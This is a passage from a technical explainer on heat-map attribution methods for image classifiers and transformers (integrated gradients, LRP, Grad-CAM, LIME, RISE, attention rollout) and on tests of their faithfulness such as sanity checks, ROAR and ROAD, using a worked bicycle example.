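With a baseline of 0, the line passes through the points x = 2α. The slope is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that, so the integral is 1/2. The attribution is therefore 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the full change in f. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

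A program approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. In the example, five steps fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying the average slope, 2/5, by the total distance, 2, gives 0.8. Completeness requires the answer to be 1, so the user can tell that more steps are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%.

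The attribution depends on the baseline. In the same example, a baseline of 0.5 gives an attribution of 0.5, because the output was already 0.5 at the start of the line. A baseline of 1 gives 0, and a baseline of −1, which is a valid input but makes no sense as a number of wheels, gives 2. Each attribution is the correct change in output from its baseline.

For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. The factor x_i − x′_i is then zero for any black pixel, so the bicycle's black tyres get no credit even if the network relies on them. A white baseline allows the tyres to get credit but gives none to white paint on the frame. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gets a score near zero and contains no signal. They acknowledge that an image of random noise also qualifies, but say in favour of black that it may show edges more cleanly. That argument is about how the map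 looks, so it concerns plausibility more than faithfulness. *MambaLIFT* (2026) describes a later method, Expected Gradients, which averages the result over many baselines instead of relying on one, though someone still has to choose which images to use.

The straight line is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among single-path methods, only the straight line always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. In the earlier example of ReLU(front wheel + back wheel − 1), where each wheel seemed to deserve full credit, integrated gradients with a baseline of no wheels gives each wheel 1/2.

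The formula also works for text, where the inputs are the numbers in each token's vector and the baseline is usually a vector of zeros.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. In the method, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the output unit starts with a relevance equal to f(x). A program then passes this relevance backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every layer:

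f(x) = … = Σ_k R_k = Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_pixels R

Here k runs over the units of one layer and i over those of the layer below. Each unit k shares out its relevance in proportion to what it received from below when the network classified the picture:

R_i = Σ_k R_k · (a_i w_ik) / (Σ_h a_h w_hk)

where a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ik is the weight from i to k. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 6 received 3 from a wheel detector, 1 from a frame detector and −1 from a fur detector, 3 in all. The three detectors then get 6, 2 and −2, which add up to 6.

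Conservation alone doesn't determine how to divide the total. A program could ignore the signs and split the 6 in the proportions 3 : 1 : 1, giving 3.6, 1.2 and 1.2. These still add up to 6, but fur now counts as evidence for a bicycle. Bach and colleagues use a similar counterexample to show that a decomposition can satisfy conservation and still be meaningless.

The proportional rule has its own trouble when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with a relevance of 1 received 3 and −2.9, the total is 0.1 and the shares are 30 and −29. The LRP-ε variant adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions:

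R_i = Σ_k R_k · a_i (w_ik + γ w_ik⁺) / Σ_h a_h (w_hk + γ w_hk⁺)

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1 the shares become about 1.9 and −0.9. Samek and colleagues recommend this rule for the lower convolutional layers and other rules elsewhere, so two people who both report an LRP map may have computed different things. Constant terms in the network can also absorb some of the relevance, and then conservation is only approximate.

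Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. In the previous section's example, one network computes 3a + b directly, where a stands for wheels and b for bricks, and the other gets the same result from the sum and difference of a and b. With a = 2 and b = 1, both output 7. Under a common LRP rule that counts only positive contributions, the first network gives wheels 6 and bricks 1, while the second gives them 5 and 2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 6 and 1 for both. The two networks calculate the answer differently, so a difference between their maps isn't necessarily a mistake. But a reader who sees only the map can't tell whether a score reflects the photograph, the network's structure or the choice of rule.

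LRP is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. In tests by Samek and colleagues on VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, LRP produced 204 explanations per second, while integrated gradients, with 25 evaluations per picture, produced 5.8.

### Grad-CAM

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, doesn't go back as far as the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop at the last convolutional layer, where the units respond to fairly complex things but still have positions in the picture. Each filter k of that layer produces a grid of activations A^k. The method averages the gradient of the score over the Z positions of the grid to get one weight per filter, and then adds up the grids:

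α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂f/∂A^k_ij

L_ij = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k_ij)

Suppose one filter responds to round shapes and has a weight of 0.5 for "bicycle", and another responds to fur and has a weight of −0.2. At the front wheel, their activations are 4 and 1, so the map's value there is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. On a dog's coat, the activations are 0 and 5, which gives −1, and the ReLU turns that into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because those values probably belong to other objects, but this means the map never shows evidence against the label.

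On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights only the cat for the cat label and only the dog for the dog label. Finer pixel-level methods in the same comparison gave nearly identical pictures for both labels. An earlier method, CAM, could also distinguish between labels, but it worked only for networks that average their last grids and feed the averages straight to the classifier. Grad-CAM gives equivalent maps for those networks and works on others without retraining.

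The heat map is coarse. In VGG-16 the last grid has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, and the program stretches this grid to the size of the photograph. The averaging also loses information. If a filter raises the score on the left of the picture and lowers it equally on the right, its weight is zero and it contributes nothing to the map.

### Covering parts of the picture

The remaining family changes the photograph and runs the network again, as in the experiment with the brick wall. Occlusion analysis goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus. A program slides a grey square across the photograph and records how far the output falls at each position:

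R_i = f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − m_i))

Here m_i is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so this version blacks out the square. The output is typically the class probability. With squares 32 pixels wide that move 16 pixels at a time, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels requires running the classifier 169 times.

Occlusion covers one object at a time, which can mislead when two objects provide partly overlapping evidence. Suppose the network gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.90 when both a wall and a bicycle are visible, 0.88 with only the wall, 0.30 with only the bicycle and 0.05 with neither. Covering the wall lowers the probability by 0.60, while covering the bicycle lowers it by only 0.02. But when the wall is already covered, the bicycle raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.30.

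Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging a region's effect over every combination of the other regions:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (f(S and i visible) − f(S visible))

where S runs over all sets of regions that leave out i, and n is the number of regions. The wall gets the average of 0.60 and 0.83, which is 0.715, and the bicycle gets the average of 0.02 and 0.25, which is 0.135. Together they make 0.85, the difference between seeing everything and seeing nothing. Twenty regions already have over a million combinations, so practical versions such as SHAP test only a sample.

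LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces the network with a simple model that imitates it near one input. For images, it divides the photograph into patches of similar colour (superpixels), hides random selections of them, and records the network's output each time. Then it fits a linear model to the results. In the notation of Samek and colleagues, LIME looks for the weights v that minimise

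∫ [f(ξ) − v · ξ]² dp_x(ξ)

where ξ is an altered version of the input and p_x makes versions close to the original count most. The contribution of part i is v_i x_i. If all four versions of the bicycle photograph count equally and the linear model may include a constant, the fit gives 0.715 for the wall and 0.135 for the bicycle, the same as the Shapley values. (With more regions the two can differ.) The linear model misses each of the four probabilities by about 0.06, because a plain sum can't express that the wall matters less when the bicycle is there. LIME also depends on its superpixels. If one contains both a wheel and some bricks, the method can't separate them.

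RISE does without superpixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average output over random masks that leave it visible, and estimate it from N masks:

S(pixel) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(pixel) = 1] ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) Σ_n f(x ⊙ M_n) · M_n(pixel)

The program makes each mask by generating a small grid of random zeros and ones, enlarging it to soften the edges, and shifting it by a random amount. Masking every pixel independently would require far too many samples, and small scattered changes can disrupt a network's output. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier finds both sheep and a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep.

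In the bicycle example, RISE gives the wall a score of 0.89 and the bicycle 0.60. A region that has no effect, such as a strip of pavement, gets the overall average of 0.53, so the wall is 0.36 above that baseline and the bicycle only 0.07.

| Method | Wall | Bicycle | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.715 | 0.135 | 0 |
| LIME (four versions, equal weight) | 0.715 | 0.135 | 0 |
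| RISE | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Methods that hide parts of an image must replace the hidden pixels with something, and the replacement can itself affect the classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. The results therefore combine the effect of removing the original pixels with the effect of adding the replacement.

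Fong and Vedaldi let an optimiser choose what to cover. Their mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a constant colour, noise or a blurred version. They call the altered photograph Φ(x; m) and look for the smallest deletion that makes the probability collapse:

m* = argmin_m λ ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(Φ(x; m))

The first term charges for every pixel deleted, and λ sets the price. They also describe the opposite search, for the smallest part of the picture that preserves the output:

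m* = argmin_m λ ‖m‖₁ − f(Φ(x; m))

Deletion and preservation masks can give different heat maps. If either wheel alone is enough for the classifier to output "bicycle", the deletion mask has to cover both wheels, while the preservation mask needs to keep only one.

An unrestricted mask tends to exploit the network's weaknesses. For one photograph the optimiser drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and for another it put sharp marks in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Fong and Vedaldi therefore blur the picture in preference to painting over it, build the mask from a coarse grid (28 by 28), penalise abrupt changes within it and shift the photograph slightly at random during the search:

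min_m λ₁ ‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ ‖∇m‖^β + E_τ[f(Φ(x shifted by τ; m))]

This takes about 300 rounds of gradient descent and needs access to the network's gradients, which occlusion, LIME and RISE do not.

### Object detectors

A classifier gives one label for the whole photograph, while an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label. Explaining a detection therefore means explaining both why the box is labelled "bicycle" and why it is where it is. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that LIME and RISE can be adapted to detectors but mainly explain the label.

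D-RISE, by Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, keeps the random masks of RISE and changes what it measures. It describes each detection by its box L, its list of label probabilities P and an objectness score O, the detector's probability that the box contains any object at all. The user picks a target detection t. For every masked photograph the detector proposes many boxes, and D-RISE compares each proposal j with the target:

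s(t, j) = IoU(L_t, L_j) · cos(P_t, P_j) · O_j

IoU, intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The cosine is 1 when the label probabilities have the same proportions. Multiplying the three factors means that a proposal must do well on all of them, and D-RISE drops the last factor for detectors that don't compute objectness. The best match becomes the weight of the mask, and the heat map is the weighted sum of the masks:

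w_n = max_j s(t, j) and H = Σ_n w_n M_n

Suppose a mask hides the front wheel. The detector still finds a bicycle, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.9, but draws its box around only the rear two thirds. The overlap is 0.67, so the weight is 0.67 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.57. A weight based only on the label would barely change when the wheel is hidden.

Because the target can be any box and label, D-RISE can also examine an object that the detector missed, where a gradient method would have no output to start from. Most of the paper's examples use 5,000 masks, which took 70 seconds per photograph with the YOLOv3 detector and 170 with Faster R-CNN on a graphics processor of the time. The maps often highlight areas outside the box, such as the ski poles when the detection is a pair of skis.

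### Vision transformers

Gradients and masks work on a vision transformer much as they do on a convolutional network. Grad-CAM also works if the program arranges the tokens back into a grid. The transformer also has attention weights to examine, which an ordinary convolutional network lacks. Many vision transformers have an extra class token whose final vector determines the label, so the weights from that token to the image patches look like a ready-made heat map.

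A single layer's weights are not enough, because by then each patch's vector already contains information from other patches. Attention rollout follows the mixing through the layers. It averages the weights of all heads in layer l into a matrix A_l, adds the identity matrix I for the skip connection (which carries each token's vector past the attention step unchanged), and multiplies:

R_l = ½ (A_l + I) R_{l−1}, with R_0 = I

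The map is the class token's row in the last matrix. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that this map is the same for every label. It also uses only the attention weights and doesn't show whether a patch counted for or against the label.

Their alternative runs a form of LRP back through the network, which gives each attention weight a relevance R_b in each block b (an attention step and the layers that go with it). They multiply it by the gradient of the label's score with respect to that weight, keep the positive values, average over the heads, and only then combine the blocks:

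Ā_b = I + mean over heads (∇A_b ⊙ R_b)⁺

C = Ā_1 · Ā_2 · … · Ā_B

The class token's row of C has one score per patch, and the scores depend on the label. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) extends the approach to models that combine two inputs or have separate encoders and decoders.

Conservation is harder to maintain in a transformer than in a convolutional network because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If a weight of 0.87 is multiplied by a value of 2, the product is 1.74, and gradient × input assigns 1.74 to each, so the total is twice the product. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that this leaves some heads over- or underrepresented in the explanation. Skip connections cause a different problem. When a layer adds 100 and −99 to get 1, the proportional rule assigns 100 and −99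 to the two branches, both far larger in magnitude than the 1 being divided. Chefer and colleagues rescale the branches so that their totals stay between zero and the amount available, which gives each about 0.5 in this example.

One way to deal with the product is to treat the attention weights as fixed numbers, so that all the relevance goes to the values. But then the map can't show why the head attended where it did. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, gives half to the weights and half to the values. It sends the weights' half back through the softmax with a first-order approximation,

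R(z_j) = z_j · (R(a_j) − a_j Σ_k R(a_k))

where z_j is the score before the softmax and a_j is the weight after it, and then splits the result between queries and keys. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) had earlier used an approximation of the same general kind to carry LRP through translation models.

These rules were made for the original vision transformer, in which every patch can attend to every other. Many newer vision transformers restrict attention to small windows, merge neighbouring patches between stages or replace the softmax. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports that extending the earlier rules naively to such networks makes the relevance vanish or grow several times over, even though the map still looks reasonable and peaks on the object. It sorts the operations into four types (linear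 maps, products of two input-dependent quantities, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements) and gives each type one rule that conserves relevance. A new network that uses only these types needs no new derivation. State-space models, which mix patches through a running recurrence instead of attention, do not meet this condition, and *MambaLIFT* proposes separate rules for one of them. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) also aims to cover new networks without new derivations, by applying LRP rules to the record of operations that deep-learning programs already keep for computing gradients.

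### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

It is hard to tell how often practitioners use each method, but recent comparisons show which ones researchers still regard as standard. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 methods on eight networks. The methods include plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and RISE, and most run from two freely available software libraries. Attention rollout and AttnLRP are also included, but they could be applied to only one of the eight networks, the original kind of vision transformer.

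How well Grad-CAM works can depend heavily on the architecture. The benchmark checks whether the highest point of a map falls inside the box around the object, which a random point would do about 61% of the time. Grad-CAM succeeds on 98% of pictures with a standard convolutional network and 93% with the original vision transformer, but only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, which uses a less compute-intensive form of attention without a softmax. *HiLRP* attributes this to a missing grid of activations in the last layer. The benchmark paper, by largely the same team, found that the grid does exist. It suggests a better explanation, which is that this form of attention spreads information across all positions, so a high value in one cell no longer corresponds to that part of the picture.

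*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls attention rollout and relevance propagation the standard methods for transformers in general. Both ideas are now also used in vision-language models. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses two baselines, AttnLRP and raw attention, which is the average weight from a generated word to each image token over all layers and heads. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies LRP while such a model is running to reduce false statements. When a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders cannot access its gradients or activations. They are limited to occlusion, LIME and RISE, and can use these only if the service returns a usable score.

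### What a heat map leaves out

A red patch on the front wheel shows where something mattered, but not what it was. The network may have responded to the round outline, the spokes, the black rubber or the contrast with the bricks, and all of these would colour the same pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues had this problem with a cat that a network had labelled "tiger cat". The Grad-CAM map highlighted the cat but did not show why the network chose that breed. When they multiplied it by a finer pixel-level map, stripes, ears and eyes appeared. A person looking at that picture would guess that the stripes decided the label, though the map has no separate score for "striped".

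A heat map also doesn't show how the network combined the features it detected. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method, integrated gradients, doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. For example, the network ReLU(front + back − 1) needs both wheels to output 1, while 1 − ReLU(1 − front − back) needs only one. When both wheels are visible, both networks output 1, and integrated gradients with a baseline of no wheels assigns 1/2 to each wheel. The two heat maps are therefore identical, even though hiding one wheel would reduce the first network's output to 0 and leave the second's at 1.

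## Testing whether heat maps show what the classifier used

A heat map that doesn't show how features combine can still be faithful if the pixels it marks in red are the ones that affected the output. This is difficult to check because researchers usually don't know which pixels those are. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who already knew what mattered to a network would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test heat maps indirectly, mostly by damaging the network to see whether the map changes, or by damaging the picture to see whether the output changes.

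Checking that the map falls on the object is easier, but it answers a different question. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, compare two ways of training a bird classifier, and one of their five measures is the share of the heat map that lies on the background:

F_bg = (sum of scores on background pixels) / (sum of all scores)

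A low value counts as good. For the network that relied on the brick wall, the Shapley values were 0.715 for the wall and 0.135 for the bicycle, so 84% of the map would lie on the background. The map would get a bad score for correctly showing that the network relied on the wall. A measure like this can't distinguish faults in the map from faults in the network.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

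Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then those of the block below it, and so on through 17 blocks until no learned weights remained. At each stage they compared the new heat map with the original.

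Guided backpropagation did worst. It computes the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back, which gives unusually crisp pictures. These pictures stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation picture by the Grad-CAM map, had the same problem. Selvaraju and colleagues had used Guided Grad-CAM when they saw the stripes of the "tiger cat", so the stripes are weak evidence of what their network used.

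The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps both changed, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. By one of their measures, though, the Grad-CAM maps for Inception stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided backpropagation maps did. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. When the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but it stayed high when absolute values were used, as in many published heat maps.

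The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input, so a white handwritten 3 on a black background keeps its shape in the map whatever the weights are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also attribute the similarity to this multiplication in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, and add that the conclusions for images don't carry over directly to text.

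In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for its label. They also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, and its output looked so much like some of the heat maps that a person judging by eye could easily accept it as an explanation.

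### Disputes over the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test's result depends on the task. If a picture contains only a digit, a trained network and one with random weights both respond mainly to the digit, so accurate heat maps for the two networks look alike.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what a random one would respond to. In one, each picture joins two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depends only on the first kind. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained, but both halves when its weights were random, so its maps can depend on the weights. The evidence is mainly a set of example maps, and it doesn't show that guided backpropagation is faithful on ordinary photographs. Yona and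 Greenfeld agree that a map that doesn't depend on the network is useless for debugging it. They conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it doesn't separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, find fault with the way the test measures change. A common measure, structural similarity, contains the factor

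(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore pass with an excellent score. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of why they did well.

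They also object that the test randomises the upper layers first. Write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to the flat surface of a lake, no choice of weights in g can make the output depend on the lake, so a faithful map will leave it blank before and after g is randomised. Skip connections preserve even more. When the team randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the 1,000 label scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones. This argument explains why a good map might change only a little at first. It weakens as the randomisation reaches the lowest layers, and guided backpropagation maps barely changed even then.

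Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, which ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Several of the team had developed LRP and so had an interest in the outcome, but their point about noise is mathematical, and anyone can check it. In 2023 Anna Hedström and colleagues proposed two fixes. One averages each map over noisy copies of the picture before the comparison, so that noise raises a method's score less. The other drops the comparison and measures how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random.

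### Hiding the highlighted pixels

Deletion and insertion curves, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised along with RISE, test a heat map against the network's output. For deletion, a program hides pixels from highest score to lowest and records the label's probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For insertion, the program starts with an empty picture and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, and a larger area is better.

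If we treat the wall and the bicycle in the earlier occlusion example as two steps of equal size, a map that ranks the wall first gives the deletion curve 0.90, 0.30, 0.05, with an area of 0.39. One that ranks the bicycle first gives 0.90, 0.88, 0.05, with an area of 0.68. A lower area is better, so the first map correctly gets the better score, even though the second would look better to most people.

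A photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall for that reason rather than because the important pixels are gone. To measure how large this effect can be, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A trained ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ordinary test pictures correctly got only 0.5% of the damaged ones right. New networks trained on pictures with the same kind of damage got 63.53% right. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still there, and the first network had failed largely because it had not been trained on such pictures.

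### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore built the retraining into the test, which they call ROAR (remove and retrain). For each explanation method, they compute a heat map for every training and test picture, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and train five new networks from scratch on the altered pictures. A better map should make the new networks' accuracy fall further. The experiment covered 18 variants of explanation methods and required 540 altered data sets, made from ImageNet and from collections of food and bird photographs.

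They first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 numbers per example, only four of which carried information about the label. They used a deliberately bad ranking that put the 12 useless numbers first. When they removed those numbers without retraining the classifier, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking had been good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

On photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels, on every data set and at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge filter. Averaging the scores over 15 noisy copies of each photograph, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain why, though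 they noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the picture.

A bad ROAR score doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, because the retrained network is a different network. Suppose the original network relied on the bricks, and a faithful map highlights them. The program removes the bricks from every photograph, but the new network learns to recognise the bicycle, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score even though it was right. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem of redundant information, and they test several levels of removal partly because of it. They argue that a large fall in accuracy is better evidence, since the removed pixels were then very likely informative to the original network too.

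Even a large fall in accuracy after retraining can be misleading. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared removing random single pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither method uses any information about a network. With half of each bird photograph gone, retrained networks scored 71% when single pixels were removed and 28% when a rectangle was removed. ROAR therefore gives better results to maps with solid blobs, whether or not the blobs are in the right place.

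The team then blurred the maps of several methods before running the test. A blur uses only the map itself, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality it can't add information about the network:

I(Z; blurred map | X) ≤ I(Z; map | X)

Here Z stands for the network and the explanation method, X is the picture, and I is mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about one quantity from another. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some of the improvements were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect on a smaller scale, when smoothing its own maps made them perform as well as Grad-CAM.

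Song and colleagues also give a small example in which a map gains a perfect score by losing all its information. Each picture has two random pixels, and the label is the value of the first. An informative map points to the first pixel for one network and the second for another, so removing the highlighted pixel sometimes leaves the label readable. A map that always points to the first pixel reveals nothing about either network, but removing that pixel destroys the label every time. However, a noisy map can contain information that a simple ranking of pixels doesn't use, and blurring may bring it out by averaging neighbouring scores. The improved scores therefore don't show that blurred maps are worse, because ROAR scores can improve whether blurring loses information or makes it easier to use.

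### Holes that reveal the label

The shape or position of the removed region can also reveal the answer. Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, the program paints over it, and the retrained network can get the answer from the position of the painted patch. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this happens with real photographs. They trained a network only on the black-and-white masks that showed which pixels a method had selected, and it named the object correctly almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for the full pictures.

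They split the result of a retraining test into three parts:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where C is the label, M the mask and x′ the picture after filling in the holes. The first term on the right is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask reveals about the label, and the third cancels it only if the holes are hard to spot in the finished picture.

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), therefore hides the holes by setting each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 120 and the diagonal ones 90, the missing pixel gets 4 × 120/6 + 4 × 90/12 = 110 before the noise is added. Where neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

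Rong and colleagues checked whether removing the most important pixels first ranked eight explanation methods in the same order as removing the least important first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, essentially no agreement, when the holes were filled with a fixed colour, and 0.61 with the new filling. When the most important pixels were removed first, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad ranked last among four related methods with the fixed colour but first with the new filling. Retraining also no longer had much effect on the rankings, so ROAD leaves it out. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and more than an hour with ROAR.

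ROAD still gives better scores to blobs. When Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### One breast MRI classifier, several verdicts

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much these choices matter for a single classifier. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion, then ran deletion tests on 116 scans, hiding patches in four ways. Three of these replaced the patch with a black far darker than anything in the scans, an equally extreme white, or the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the patch, so it needs no replacement value.

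The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of their methods, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout is a version of attention rollout that uses gradients, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradient over the picture.

| Heat map | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
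| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method is much better than a random map, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the same HiResCAM maps are clearly better than random. The order of the top two methods changes from column to column, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the small difference between them may be due to chance.

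The ranking changes more sharply when the maps don't have to explain one particular diagnosis. Attention rollout gives the same map for all three diagnoses, while Grad-CAM gives a separate one for each, which is an advantage when the test follows the probability of a single diagnosis. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over the three diagnoses, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM then fell from joint first (0.336) to last (0.475), behind even the last layer's raw attention weights (0.407). This suggests that much of Grad-CAM's lead came from having a map specific to the diagnosis being tested. It doesn't show that Grad-CAM is bad, because averaging the maps makes it a somewhat different method.

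The classifier was right on only 57% of the scans, and the rankings might differ for a more accurate one. The team recommends attention masking for transformers, which is sensible because it avoids having to choose a filling, but it isn't available for convolutional networks. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) instead proposes a benchmark that evaluates methods across many settings, so that a single favorable setting has less effect on the results.

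### Pictures with a known answer

*FunnyBirds* (2023) avoids the problem of holes in another way, by using computer-generated pictures of birds made of separate parts. A program can draw the same bird without its beak, leaving no grey patch. The drop in the network's score then estimates how much the beak mattered. If removing the beak lowers the score by four points and removing the wings lowers it by one, a heat map that puts most of its red on the wings is wrong. The benchmark converts different kinds of explanation into one score per part, so it could compare 24 combinations of network and explanation method.

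These estimates are closer to a right answer than anything available for ordinary photographs. However, removing one part at a time has the same weakness as occlusion when two parts, such as the beak and the tail, provide overlapping evidence. A method that does well on cartoon birds may also do badly on photographs, where objects have no list of parts and backgrounds vary much more.

### An impossibility theorem

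The tests so far measure how well particular methods do. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit for all methods that are both complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the network just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get alone.

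Suppose a user wants to know whether making one patch of a picture slightly brighter would raise the score. Let x be the brightness of the patch, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. In network A, the score is x. In network B, the score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and is still falling there. Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so every complete method gives the patch an attribution of 1 in both networks. But brightening the patch raises the score in A and lowers it in B, and the user can't tell from the attribution which network they have.

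The theorem generalises this example. Take any two behaviours that a network might have near the picture, and let the user guess between them from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct guess over all networks with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

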